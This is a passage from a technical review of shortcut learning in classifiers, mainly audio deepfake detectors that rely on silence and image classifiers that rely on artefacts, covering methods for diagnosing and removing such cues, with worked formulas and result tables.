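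Bordovský's reason applies to all the datasets above. Close enough inspection will always find some difference between two sources, and removing every difference would leave a detector with nothing to detect. Inspecting the recordings can show how large a difference is, but not whether it also appears in recordings from other sources. He concludes that only an out-of-distribution test can show this, and suggests using human piano recordings from an independent source.

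He had only a few tracks from outside his dataset. The network misclassified one from Udio, another generator, and classified two punk rock tracks as human-made with full confidence, although one was generated. These three tracks show that the detector can fail on unfamiliar music, but they don't settle the question about brightness. Genre affects so much besides brightness that the network might have failed even if it had learned a real trace of generation.

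Success on an independent set of piano recordings would not rule out dependence on brightness either, if those recordings were also bright. DeGrave and colleagues made the same point about chest X-rays from a second hospital. A better test would change only the brightness of individual recordings, to see whether the detector depends on it. It would also include human recordings from several studios, some of them darker than Suno's tracks, to see whether that dependence leads to errors.

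The cutoff at 18,000 Hz doesn't fit neatly into either of Bordovský's categories. It is a real trace of Suno's output, because it came from the generator and not from the way he collected the tracks. But even a real trace like this can stop distinguishing generated files from human recordings, since Suno's makers could remove it in the next version and anyone can limit a human recording to the same range.

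## 2014 to 2026: how the shortcuts are found

Bordovský compared piano recordings and found differences in loudness and bandwidth, but the comparison could not show whether his network used them. Anyone checking a detector has to find the artefacts that predict the label and then work out which of them the detector depends on. It makes sense to start with the tests that need the fewest resources. Comparing the classes requires only the files, and a baseline requires only one small classifier. Heatmaps and interventions require the trained detector and sometimes retraining. An out-of-distribution test requires data that someone else has prepared independently.

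### Comparing the classes

The comparison should cover duration, silence at each end, loudness, border pixels, original image size, file format and compression quality. Plotting each property separately for the two classes is often enough to show a large difference.

Rubio and colleagues compared eleven acoustic properties of genuine and fake ASVspoof recordings. They measured each difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

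D = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2,

where P and Q are the distributions of the property in the two classes and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With entropy in bits, D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose that 80% of genuine recordings and 10% of fakes begin with more than half a second of silence. The divergence for this yes-or-no property is then 0.40.

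In the 2019 data, properties of the parts without speech strongly separated real from fake speech in both the training and the evaluation recordings. They separated the 2021 evaluation recordings less well. They hardly separated the ASVspoof 5 evaluation recordings at all, because the organisers had trimmed these parts and evened out the loudness. The ASVspoof 5 training recordings still had the differences, so adding them to the 2019 training set made the silence cue stronger, even though it also added new kinds of fake speech.

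Such a comparison covers only the properties that somebody thought to measure. Comparing the length and loudness of the GTZAN excerpts, for example, would not have revealed the inaudible frequencies. A large difference in a property also doesn't prove that a detector uses it.

### Baselines without the signal

An artefact-only baseline classifies the data using one or more of these differences, and its error rate measures how well they predict the class. When Elabid and Arar added recording length and the amount of padding to their silence-only classifier, its equal error rate (EER) on the 2019 evaluation set barely changed, from 18.82% to 18.75%.

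Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, connect such a baseline to the detector's own output. They measure one suspected property w, such as the share of silence, and estimate how common each value is in the two classes. Each test recording then gets the score

ℓ = ln(p(w | genuine) / p(w | fake)).

For a given value of a property, such as the length of silence, ℓ is the natural log of the value's frequency in genuine recordings divided by its frequency in fakes. If the value is four times as common in genuine recordings, ℓ is ln 4, or 1.39, and if it is equally common in both, ℓ is 0. Researchers then use regression to test whether the detector's scores rise with ℓ after controlling for whether each recording is genuine or fake. A clear rise suggests that the detector relies on the property. But this is only a correlation, and the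 detector may be responding to something else, since recordings with long silences may also share a microphone or a group of speakers.

Researchers can also train a simple model, called a probe, to predict the artefact from a network's internal features. Elabid and Arar trained probes on the features of every WavLM layer to predict how much of the four-second window a recording filled, and the probes explained 90% to 96% of the variation. The rest of the window is padding, so the features also contained information about the amount of padding. Yet a baseline that used only the padding predicted the label at close to chance. A successful probe shows that the features contain the information, but not that the information predicts the label or that the classifier uses it.

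Training a classifier on data with the signal hidden can reveal cues that nobody has listed. Researchers have done this with images that had black squares over the lungs and with only the silent parts of interviews. If the classifier does well, the remaining data predicts the label, though a detector that receives the whole input may still ignore those cues. If it does poorly, the dataset may still contain shortcuts, such as traces of compression or contrast in the hidden part.

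### Heatmaps and spectral relevance analysis

Heatmaps can suggest which cues a trained network uses even when nobody suspects a particular one. But inspecting thousands of them by eye is slow, and people miss patterns. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis to sort them into groups, and this is how they found the smooth borders on aeroplane pictures. It has five steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of a class. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the class score and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 4.5 and 1.5. The relevance of all the pixels adds up to the class score.
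2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which makes them faster to compare.
3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering. This method links each heatmap to others that resemble it and looks for groups with few links between them.
4. Estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues, a series of numbers calculated from the links. A large gap between two successive eigenvalues indicates well-separated groups.
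5. Inspect the pictures and heatmaps in each group, especially the unusual ones.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to an older type of classifier that recognised horses in the PASCAL VOC photographs. They found four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on wooden hurdles and other surroundings. In the other two, it relied on a line of text naming the picture's source, which appeared in different places in upright and wide photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this text. A neural network with similarly high accuracy relied on the horse and rider instead.

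The heatmaps suggested that the older classifier relied on the text, and editing the pictures confirmed it. Cutting out the text greatly weakened that classifier's evidence for a horse but hardly affected the neural network. Pasting the text onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

A heatmap shows which part of an input a network uses, but not which property of that part matters. Relevance along the edge of a brain scan could come from the brain's true size or from the border that masking created. Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal explanation would trace the whole causal chain from input to output, and that no method yet does this.

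An ordinary-looking heatmap does not rule out a shortcut. Loudness, contrast and compression affect the entire input, so the relevance may be spread over it or fall on the speech or object itself. Missing silence is even harder to show, since a fake recording that starts immediately has no silent region to highlight. Shrinking the heatmaps may also blur a cue that is only one or two pixels wide.

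### Making a detector perfect or worse than chance

Sturm's tempo experiment changed one property of the test recordings. Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, also changed the training recordings, so that they could decide which shortcut was available. They took the 2019 ASVspoof recordings of synthetic and converted speech and altered every recording in a chosen class in one of five ways:

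- compressing it as an MP3 file at a random bit rate between 16 and 256 kilobits per second, then decoding it
- adding white noise, with the speech between 0 and 30 decibels stronger than the noise
- adjusting its loudness to a random level within a fixed range
- replacing some of the frames without speech with zeros
- applying μ-law coding, which rounds the samples to 255 unevenly spaced levels

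Some experiments altered the same class in the training and test data, so the alteration remained a reliable cue. Others altered one class in training and the opposite class in testing, so a detector that had learned the cue would be misled. The labels and the number of recordings stayed the same.

Sahidullah and colleagues extended the experiment to AASIST, the detector that works on the raw waveform. They trained it with RawBoost, an augmentation method that adds distortion and noise to the training recordings. The table gives their EERs for AASIST and for a Gaussian mixture model, whose results match those of Shim and colleagues. The first figure in each cell is the EER when the researchers altered the genuine training recordings, and the second is for when they altered the fake ones.

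| Alteration | Mixture model, same class in test | Mixture model, opposite class in test | AASIST, same class in test | AASIST, opposite class in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 0.00%, 0.00% | 99.99%, 97.85% | 0.88%, 0.52% | 35.96%, 36.03% |
| White noise | 0.00%, 0.01% | 99.98%, 99.99% | 0.22%, 0.01% | 99.82%, 99.95% |
| Loudness | 7.61%, 7.83% | 8.44%, 9.00% | 2.20%, 1.32% | 7.79%, 9.88% |
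| Zeros in non-speech | 2.40%, 0.57% | 81.67%, 90.53% | 1.33%, 0.56% | 1.90%, 27.06% |
| μ-law coding | 0.41%, 0.38% | 78.79%, 82.02% | 1.98%, 1.62% | 2.26%, 1.64% |

On the unaltered data, the mixture model had an error of 7.92%. When the same class was compressed with MP3 in training and testing, the model appeared perfect. When the compression switched to the other class for testing, its error was almost 100%, because it ranked nearly every fake above nearly every genuine recording. AASIST was less sensitive to MP3 and μ-law coding but learned the noise just as completely, even though RawBoost had also added noise during training.

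These experiments show that a detector can learn a cue that perfectly predicts the label, but not that it learned this cue from the original data, where the association may be weak or absent. To test that, Sahidullah and colleagues also trained on the original recordings and altered only one class of the test data. Placing zeros in the non-speech parts of the genuine recordings raised the mixture model's error to 87.18%, while doing the same to the fakes lowered it to 1.82%. The model therefore treated the zeros as evidence of a fake, even though the researchers had not added any to its training data.

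AASIST's error rate hardly changed, at 1.82% and 1.56%. It may still use silence, because an intervention can detect reliance only on the property it changes, and the zeros preserve the length of each pause. Zhang and colleagues had found that AASIST benefited mainly from this timing.

Making the same change to both classes can affect one more than the other. When Sahidullah and colleagues placed zeros in the non-speech parts of all the test recordings, the mixture model's error rose to 65.10%, worse than chance. Genuine recordings contain more silence, so the zeroing probably changed more of their content.

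### Partial cues and shifts in scores

Artefacts in real datasets rarely affect all of one class and none of the other. Sahidullah and colleagues therefore varied the share of altered recordings in each class of the test data. A simple calculation shows what to expect from a detector that uses nothing but the artefact. Suppose it calls every altered recording genuine, and the alteration is present in a share p of the genuine recordings and a share q of the fakes. It then misses 1 − p of the genuine recordings and accepts q of the fakes, so its average error is

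(1 − p + q) / 2.

The error depends only on the difference between p and q. It is 0% if only the genuine recordings have the artefact, 50% if the artefact is equally common in both classes, and 100% if only the fakes have it. Detectors trained with one class altered followed roughly this pattern in most of the experiments, most clearly with noise. The error of detectors trained on the original recordings changed much less overall, and depended mainly on the share of genuine recordings that were altered.

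An error rate does not show how far an alteration moves the scores. Both teams therefore fitted a linear model to the detectors' standardised scores:

score = μ + d·y + β₁Δ₁ + β₂Δ₂ + remaining variation.

Here μ is a constant, y is 1 for genuine recordings and 0 for fakes, and d is the usual difference between the classes. Δ₁ is 0 if the test recording received the same treatment as the genuine training recordings and 1 if it did not. Δ₂ is defined the same way for the fake training recordings. The reported coefficients are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the artefact widens the gap between the classes by 2β when it appears in the same class in testing as in training, and narrows it by 2β when it appears in the other class.

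For the mixture model with MP3 compression, d was 0.287 and β was 0.513. The gap was 0.287 + 1.026 = 1.31 when the compression stayed with its class and 0.287 − 1.026 = −0.74 when it switched, so after the switch fakes scored higher than genuine recordings on average. For loudness, β was only 0.002, and the gap stayed at about 0.81. The statistical model behind d and β assumes that the effect is equally strong in both directions and leaves much of the variation in individual scores unexplained, so it describes the average effect better than the results for individual recordings.

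### Separating shortcuts from domain shift

Rubio and colleagues use a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, to distinguish shortcuts from domain shift. Arrows lead from a speech synthesiser to the intrinsic traces of synthesis, Z, and to the traces of its particular pipeline, C_d. No arrow leads from the synthesiser to the effects of codecs and transmission lines, C_i, so those effects do not depend on whether the speech is real.

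Comparing the classes had already shown that silence predicts the label. To show that a network also depends on silence, researchers would ideally change only C_d and hold Z fixed. Nobody can do this directly, so they edited the parts of the recordings without speech, which should leave the traces of synthesis in the speech intact. If a detector then fails, it probably relied on the non-speech parts.

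They tested detectors built on XLS-R, a large speech model, with the 2019 evaluation recordings. One was trained with standard RawBoost augmentation and another with targeted augmentation, which trimmed non-speech from some training recordings and added echoes, background noise, codec effects and masking. They attached four seconds of zeros or white noise to either the fake evaluation recordings alone or both the fake and real ones. They measured performance by a detection cost, which weights missed fakes and false alarms, and kept the decision threshold that had worked best on the unaltered recordings.

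Rubio and colleagues report the relative change in cost,

δ = (cost after the edit − original cost) / original cost.

Adding zeros before the fakes gave δ = 63.73 for the standard detector and 0.49 for the detector with targeted augmentation. The first figure is so large partly because that detector's original cost was only 0.004. Multiplying each original cost by 1 + δ gives the approximate absolute costs:

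| Added before the speech | Standard augmentation | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.004 | 0.203 |
| Zeros, fakes only | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Zeros, both classes | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Noise, fakes only | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Noise, both classes | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The standard detector clearly depended on the non-speech parts. Adding four seconds of zeros to the fakes made them pass as genuine, but adding the same zeros to the genuine recordings did not worsen the detector's performance any further. This is what one would expect if the detector had learned to associate long silences with real speech. It also counts against the explanation that the detector simply failed on unfamiliar input, even though four seconds is much longer than the silences in its training data.

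Targeted augmentation made the detector much less sensitive to the edits, but raised its detection cost on the original recordings about 50-fold. The standard detector did no worse even with silence added to the fakes. The augmentation also added noise, echoes and codecs, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase in cost came from losing the silence cue.

The network's internal features support the diagnosis. In the detectors with standard augmentation, adding non-speech made the features of same-class recordings less similar and those of opposite-class recordings more similar. Adding ASVspoof 5 to the training data did not remove the problem. Noise before the fakes still raised the standard detector's detection cost from 0.006 to about 0.12, which is consistent with the silence differences that the comparison had found in the added data.

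Rubio and colleagues also examined the effects of telephone codecs in the 2021 data. The GSM mobile codec raised the cost by a factor of 0.81 for the standard detector and 0.68 for the other. Silence affected the two detectors very differently, but the codec affected them similarly, which the researchers take as a sign of domain shift. Removing all sound below 2,000 Hz badly harmed every detector. They attribute this to the loss of real evidence of synthesis, because much of the speech is in that range.

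Relative changes can mislead when they compare datasets with different starting costs. For the standard detector, noise before the fakes gave δ = 65.95 on the 2019 data but only 0.67 on the 2021 data. Rubio and colleagues link this drop to the weaker association between silence and the label in 2021, but most of it came from the higher starting cost of 0.302. The absolute increase was about 0.20, not far below the 0.26 on the 2019 data, so the detector was still sensitive to silence.

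### Trimming in four combinations

Elabid and Arar trained and tested on every combination of trimmed and untrimmed recordings, because trimming only the test set doesn't separate the effect of losing a cue from that of unfamiliar input, and trimming everything doesn't show how the original detector behaves. They left WavLM Base unchanged and trained a small classifier on the features from each of its 12 layers. These results are for layer 4 with statistics pooling, which summarises each feature by its mean and standard deviation over time.

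| Training recordings | Tested with silence | Tested without silence |
|---|---|---|
| With silence | 1.48% | 7.75% |
| Trimmed | 5.37% | 5.99% |

For the classifier trained with silence, the effect of trimming the test recordings is

7.75 − 1.48 = 6.27 percentage points.

This shows how much its error rises when the silence disappears. For the classifier trained on trimmed recordings, the same change raises the error by only

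5.99 − 5.37 = 0.62 points.

The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

0.62 − 6.27 = −5.65 points.

The interaction of −5.65 means that about 90% of the harm from trimming appeared only in the classifier that had learned from recordings with silence. If trimming had only damaged the speech, such as by removing quiet consonants, it should have harmed both classifiers by similar amounts, and the interaction would be near zero. The 95% interval, calculated by repeatedly resampling the speakers, runs from −6.55 to −4.78, so the choice of speakers is unlikely to explain the result.

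Unfamiliar input does not convincingly explain the increase either, because the classifier trained without silence did slightly better on recordings with silence, which were unfamiliar to it, than on trimmed ones. Its error on trimmed recordings was 5.99% (the last cell), so the speech itself contained plenty of evidence. Retraining on trimmed recordings removed 1.76 of the 6.27 points of added error, leaving an increase of 4.51. Comparing only 1.48% with 5.99% would therefore underestimate how much the original classifier depended on silence.

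With the 40-decibel threshold used here, the test effect ranged from 6.3 to 19.9 points across all layers. The interaction at layer 4 grew to −11.15 points with the stricter 15-decibel threshold, but some of that may reflect lost speech, so the larger figure isn't necessarily a better estimate of reliance on silence.

### Silence and the ranking of layers

Researchers compare the layers of speech models to learn which ones hold evidence of synthesis and which to use in a detector. A shortcut can distort this comparison. Elabid and Arar ranked the 12 layers by error, first with silence left in the recordings and then with it trimmed from both the training and test recordings. They compared the two rankings by Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of layers in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. On the 2019 evaluation set τ was 0.58,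 which means that 52 of the 66 pairs kept their order and 14 reversed it.

| Layer | Error with silence | Error after trimming | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.15% | 15.97% | 6th to 12th |
| 2 | 2.78% | 11.90% | 5th to 10th |
| 3 | 1.61% | 8.67% | 3rd to 5th |
| 4 | 1.48% | 5.99% | 2nd to 3rd |
| 5 | 1.37% | 5.03% | Remained 1st |
| 6 | 2.37% | 5.26% | 4th to 2nd |

The best layer did not change at the 40-decibel threshold, but the early layers looked much worse without silence. At 15 decibels, the best layer moved from 5 to 6. At 20 decibels, it moved only when the classifier received the mean of each feature without the standard deviation. Silence can influence a detector's design as well as its score, because a developer would use the development set to choose a layer, and on that set layer 3 was best with silence and layer 5 was best after trimming at any of the three thresholds.

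Elabid and Arar's probes predicted the length of the opening silence about equally well from every layer, so the early layers' much larger loss of accuracy was not due to their being the only layers with information about silence. Their study does not explain what caused the larger loss.

### Testing on independently prepared data

An out-of-distribution test shows how well a detector works on other data, but a drop in performance can come from domain shift, and a high score can come from a shortcut that both datasets share. Combining the test with an intervention makes the result easier to interpret. Elabid and Arar repeated their four-way comparison on In-the-Wild, the dataset of public-figure clips, without training on any of it. They also separated the clips by length, because the classifier received only the central four seconds of longer clips. The figures are again for layer 4 with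 statistics pooling.

| Training and test recordings | All clips | Up to 4 seconds | Longer than 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with silence | 18.26% | 20.34% | 16.65% |
| Only test trimmed | 17.63% | 19.44% | 16.57% |
| Only training trimmed | 16.93% | 19.65% | 12.81% |
| Both trimmed | 15.08% | 17.43% | 12.70% |

Trimming only the test clips changed the overall error by 0.63 points. Someone who had run only this experiment, on these clips alone, might have concluded that the classifier ignored silence, although the 2019 data show that it depended on silence. The change may have been small partly because the genuine clips had little silence to remove. Trimming shortened them by a median of 0.01 seconds, compared with 1.17 seconds for genuine recordings in the 2019 evaluation set.

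The longer clips show the effect of training with silence more clearly, because taking their central four seconds had already cut off both ends, and trimming them first made almost no difference. Trimming the training recordings lowered the error on these clips from 16.65% to 12.81%. Since the test input was the same, this improvement must come from what the classifier had learned. It suggests that the silence in the 2019 recordings had kept the classifier from learning features of speech that also work elsewhere. The size of the benefit is uncertain. For all clips together, trimming both sets lowered the error by 3.18 points, with a 95% interval from a 6.53-point reduction to a 0.29-point increase.

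## 2015 to 2026: how the shortcuts are removed, and what removal costs

A developer who knows that a network uses the silence, borders or compression of its inputs can either repair the data or constrain the model. Repairing the data works best when the original files still exist. It removes the cue before any network is trained, so one repair works for every architecture, and checking it with an artefact-only baseline takes little compute. Constraining the model makes more sense when the artefact covers part of the signal, when the original files are unavailable, or when retraining the network from scratch would cost too much.

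### Repairs to the data

The most obvious repair is to prepare every class with the same pipeline. This is difficult if one class has already been through an irreversible step. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an opaque watermark, which destroys the pixels underneath and is therefore easier to add to clean pictures than to remove from marked ones. For the same reason, Grommelt and colleagues compressed the fake pictures instead of restoring the real ones, though compression may also destroy some genuine traces of generation.

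The same preparation step can also affect the classes differently. Tinauer and colleagues' skull-stripping software extracted brains of different sizes in different studies, and trimming shortens genuine ASVspoof recordings far more than fake ones.

A second repair is to balance the cue, so that each of its values is equally common in every class. With two classes of equal size, discarding the surplus recordings leaves this share of the data:

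share kept = Σ min(p(w), q(w)),

where p(w) and q(w) are the shares of genuine and fake recordings with the value w. If 80% of genuine recordings and 10% of fakes start with a long silence, the share kept is 0.1 + 0.2, or 30%. A cue that separates the classes perfectly leaves nothing.

A developer can instead keep all the recordings and give the rare combinations more weight, but then a few fakes with long silences have to represent all such fakes. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that several cues at once make this worse. Three yes-or-no cues divide two classes into 16 groups, some of which may be nearly empty.

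Random excerpts only partly hide where a recording originally began. Suppose a genuine recording lasts four seconds and opens with 0.8 seconds of silence. A random 2.4-second excerpt can start anywhere in the first 1.6 seconds, so half of all excerpts start in the silence. For a fake of the same length with 0.05 seconds of silence, only 3% do. This may be why Müller and colleagues' detectors had error rates 4 to 7 percentage points lower on random excerpts when the silence was left in. Shorter excerpts hide the cue better but contain less speech, and in a partly faked recording they may miss the fake words.

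Padding can be varied in the same way. Software chooses at random, regardless of class, whether to fill a short recording with zeros, noise or repeated sound, and at which end. The kind of padding then no longer predicts the label, but the amount still reveals the original length unless the software also shortens some recordings at random. Padding can also distort the features of the speech, so Elabid and Arar use none, though they must then process recordings one at a time instead of in batches.

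Augmentation, which changes training examples at random, can break the link between cue and label, but applying it equally to all classes is often not enough. In the example above, suppose software adds a long silence to a random half of all recordings. The share with a long silence rises from 80% to 90% among genuine recordings and from 10% to 55% among fakes, so the cue still predicts the label.

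| Start of the recording | What it indicates | Before augmentation | After augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long silence | Genuine | 8 times as common | 1.6 times as common |
| Short or no silence | Fake | 4.5 times as common | 4.5 times as common |

A long silence is now only weak evidence that a recording is genuine, but the lack of one still suggests a fake as strongly as before. Adding silence to 78% of the fakes that lack it, and to no genuine recordings, would make long silences equally common in both groups. But any trace of the edit, such as a join or a different background hiss, would appear only in fakes and could become a new shortcut.

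Targeted augmentation by Rubio and colleagues made a detector less sensitive to silence but much worse on the original recordings. Training only on real clips, as AVH-Align does, avoids the link between cue and label but limits which fakes a detector can find.

### Choosing how much to trim

Trimming to remove a shortcut can cut too much. Elabid and Arar's mild threshold is 40 decibels below the loudest frame, so the frames the software drops have less than a ten-thousandth of that frame's power. At the strict threshold of 15 decibels, the dropped frames have less than about a thirtieth of that power, and some may contain quiet consonants.

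The researchers also tried 20 decibels. The table shows the median amount cut from each recording and the equal error rates (EERs) of classifiers that use features from layers 4 and 5 of WavLM and were trained and tested on trimmed recordings. The layer 4 EERs at 20 and 15 decibels are calculated by adding the reported changes to the EER without trimming.

| | 40 dB | 20 dB | 15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
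| Cut from genuine speech, 2019 evaluation set | 1.17 s | 1.56 s | 1.64 s |
| Cut from fakes, 2019 evaluation set | 0.29 s | 0.45 s | 0.51 s |
| Cut from genuine speech, In-the-Wild | 0.01 s | 0.71 s | 0.78 s |
| Cut from fakes, In-the-Wild | 0.35 s | 0.63 s | 0.71 s |
| Error on 2019 evaluation set, layer 4 | 5.99% | 8.07% | 8.27% |
| Error on In-the-Wild, layer 4 | 15.08% | 13.71% | 14.20% |
| Error on 2019 evaluation set, layer 5 | 5.03% | 5.80% | 6.20% |
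| Error on In-the-Wild, layer 5 | 16.46% | 16.42% | 16.67% |

Stricter trimming raised the error on the 2019 data for both layers. On In-the-Wild, it helped layer 4 somewhat and made almost no difference to layer 5. At 20 decibels, the software cut 0.71 seconds from a typical genuine clip. The clips contain background noise, so some of what it cut may have been noisy pauses and some may have been speech.

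At the mild setting, trimming lowered the error for the voice-conversion system A17 by 0.8 to 1.3 points, so it did not make every fake harder to detect. Damage to the speech would not explain this drop.

A strict threshold also leaves some recordings too short to use, so Elabid and Arar kept a file untrimmed if less than half a second would remain. At 40 decibels this affected at most 0.15% of the files in any set. At 15 decibels it affected 4.70% of the genuine In-the-Wild clips but only 1.76% of the fakes. Trimming meant to remove a difference between the classes therefore created another, because a larger share of the genuine clips kept their silence.

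This difference is a weak cue. A classifier that labelled every untrimmed clip as genuine and every other clip as fake would have an average error of (1 − 0.0470 + 0.0176)/2, or 48.5%. The difference could not have affected training, because the researchers used In-the-Wild only for testing. But the same rule could do more harm in a collection where one class consists mostly of very short recordings. Counting the exceptions separately for each class would reveal such an imbalance.

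### An adversarial lens

The repairs above require someone to identify the cue first, as Doersch and colleagues did with the colour fringes in their photographs. In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) automated the search for such cues in tasks like Doersch's, where a network learns from unlabelled pictures by solving a puzzle.

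They placed a second network, the lens, in front of the one that solves the puzzle. The lens alters each picture slightly, and the puzzle-solving network receives only the altered version. The researchers trained the two networks against each other. In outline, the lens minimises

λ × (difference from the original picture) − (error on the puzzle).

The lens therefore learns to make the smallest changes that do the most damage to the puzzle-solving network's performance, so that network has to find other features. λ controls how much the lens may change. If λ is too large, the picture stays as it was, including its shortcuts, while a value that is too small can let the lens erase the objects the network should learn about.

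The method relies on the cues a network exploits first also being the easiest to destroy. This is plausible for colour fringes and small watermarks. Minderer and colleagues report that networks trained on the altered pictures learned more useful features in all their tests. A wide black border is also easy to exploit, but altering it changes many pixels, so the penalty may keep the lens from removing it. The method also seems badly suited to detecting fakes, because the real traces of synthesis are often faint too, and a lens might remove them first.

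### Class Artifact Compensation

In a 2022 journal article, Anders and colleagues start from a network that has already learned an artefact. They use spectral relevance analysis, the method of grouping heatmaps described earlier, to find pictures in which the network relies on it. They then compensate for the artefact either by retraining the network with the artefact in all classes or by removing it from the network's internal features.

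They first tested the retraining on handwritten digits, after colouring 20% of the examples of one digit. The networks were right about 99% of the time on test digits coloured in the same way, only about 0.02 points better than on uncoloured digits, so the ordinary test gave almost no sign of the shortcut. When the researchers coloured every test digit, some networks fell to about 10%, the same as guessing, while others hardly changed. They then coloured 20% of the examples of every digit and continued training. Afterwards, all the networks did nearly as well on the fully coloured test set as on the ordinary one.

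Results on ImageNet photographs were less consistent. The researchers pasted artefacts such as watermarks into pictures of 100 classes and trained VGG-16 for ten more passes through the data. They gave a control copy the same extra training on unaltered pictures. When every test picture contained the artefact, the network trained with artefacts did clearly better than the control for a watermark of Chinese characters on cartons and for the cutting pattern on jigsaw puzzles. It did slightly better for the mannequin heads that often appear with stoles, and about the same for a watermark on garbage trucks. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not visibly fall.

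The cutting pattern in the jigsaw pictures may not be an artefact. Anders and colleagues note that it is the only thing that identifies the class in many of these pictures. A network that ignores it has arguably lost the feature it was meant to learn.

The projection needs no retraining. The researchers collect a network's features for pictures with and without the artefact and train a linear classifier to separate them. This gives a direction v, scaled to length 1, along which the two groups differ. They then replace each set of features x with

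x′ = x − v(vᵀx) + v(vᵀz),

where z is the average for clean pictures. The second term removes whatever x contains along v, and the third puts back the usual clean amount. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 5), then x contains 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along v. If clean pictures contain 2 on average, the formula subtracts 5 times v and gives (2, 1). Doersch and colleagues removed the green-magenta direction from their pixels in much the same way, but without putting an average back.

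Setting z to the average for pictures that have the artefact makes the same formula add the artefact instead. The retraining can therefore also work on internal features, which helps with artefacts such as mannequin heads that look different in every picture.

The projection is harmless only if nothing useful lies along v. Anders and colleagues tested the projection on the ISIC skin photographs, where coloured patches appear beside benign moles but no other lesions. They added the patch direction to the features of every picture, then applied the projection. The table gives the average probability the network assigned to the correct class and to the benign mole class.

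| Layer | Correct class: unaltered, direction added, projected | Mole class: unaltered, direction added, projected |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.97, 0.38, 0.83 | 0.51, 0.00, 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.97, 0.30, 0.96 | 0.51, 0.94, 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.97, 0.11, 0.96 | 0.51, 0.94, 0.52 |

At layer 10, adding the direction v made the network classify nearly everything as a benign mole, a dangerous error if the lesion is cancer. The projection reversed this almost completely, but it would remove anything added along v, whatever v represents. At the input layer, adding v lowered the probability of the mole class to zero, so v did not represent the patch there. The projection still restored most of the correct answers. The recovery is therefore not evidence that the network now ignores real patches. Heatmaps of unaltered photographs provide some independent support, since at layer 10 the patches became less relevant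 and the moles more relevant.

A second test shows that the projection can remove too much. A network trained to tell men from women in the Adience photographs used shirt collars as a sign of a man. The researchers estimated the collar direction from pictures of men with and without collars. Removing that direction also made uncovered ears less relevant in the heatmaps, and overall accuracy fell from 94%. In pictures of women, the removal did not reliably make the collar less relevant, probably because the direction was estimated only from pictures of men.

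### Retraining on counterexamples

Bender and colleagues use the network's own mistakes instead of estimating a single direction from labelled examples of one artefact. An image generator changes a picture just enough to make the classifier change its answer. A teacher, either a person or another program, then judges whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If it hasn't, the researchers add the altered picture to the training data with its original label. They then retrain the classifier and repeat the process.

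If a classifier recognises smiles by a copyright tag in the corner, the generator will tend to alter the tag and leave the face unchanged. The teacher sees that the person is still smiling, and training on the new example teaches the classifier that a smile can occur without the tag, even if nobody suspected the tag beforehand.

The tests used five datasets. In "Square", the classifier should judge the brightness of a small square, but the background brightness also predicts the label. In "Smiling", the opacity of a copyright tag predicts the expression. In "Blond", the classifier should judge hair colour, which is linked to sex in the photographs. Camelyon17 contains images of tissue samples, and the staining and scanner depend on the hospital. The follicle dataset contains 1,507 pictures of rat ovaries, in which the classifier should recognise a follicle's stage of growth by its layers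 of cells rather than its size.

The researchers divided each dataset into four groups, one for each combination of class and cue, and averaged the four accuracies. In the follicle data, a classifier using only size would classify 1,235 of the 1,507 pictures correctly, or 82%. It would get two groups entirely right and two entirely wrong, so its group average would be 50%.

| Method | Square | Smiling | Blond | Camelyon17 | Follicles |
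|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 51.1% | 51.3% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 65.9% |
| Random variations from an image generator | 54.9% | 63.1% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 65.9% |
| More weight for rare groups | 52.1% | 53.0% | 77.5% | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| Projection of the artefact direction | 78.6% | 65.9% | 74.4% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| Retraining with a penalty for using that direction | 78.6% | 68.7% | 74.5% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
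| Counterexamples | 94.5% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.7% | 83.9% |

Counterexamples gave the best result on four of the five datasets. The projection also improved results on all five, although Anders and colleagues had written that it would not improve generalisation because the network cannot learn new features. Evidently these networks had already learned some of the right features, which determined the prediction more often once the artefact was removed.

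The comparison gave each side an advantage it would rarely have in practice. The competing methods received perfect labels for the cue. Most of the counterexample runs used a teacher network trained on extra data that lacked the artificial link between cue and label, and anyone who had such data could train the classifier on it directly. Bender and colleagues also tested a human teacher on Square and found a clear improvement, but squares are much easier to judge than tissue.

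The teacher's judgement mattered, because accuracy fell to chance in a control where a random teacher accepted or rejected the altered pictures. The generator also mattered, because accuracy on Camelyon17 with three older generators was no better than without any repair, and in two cases it was worse.

### Keeping the heatmap inside the lungs

*Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, by Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), is intended to stop networks from using the borders and markers that DeGrave and colleagues found to be shortcuts. The paper defines framing sensitivity as the tendency of a prediction to change when the evidence stays the same but its surroundings change.

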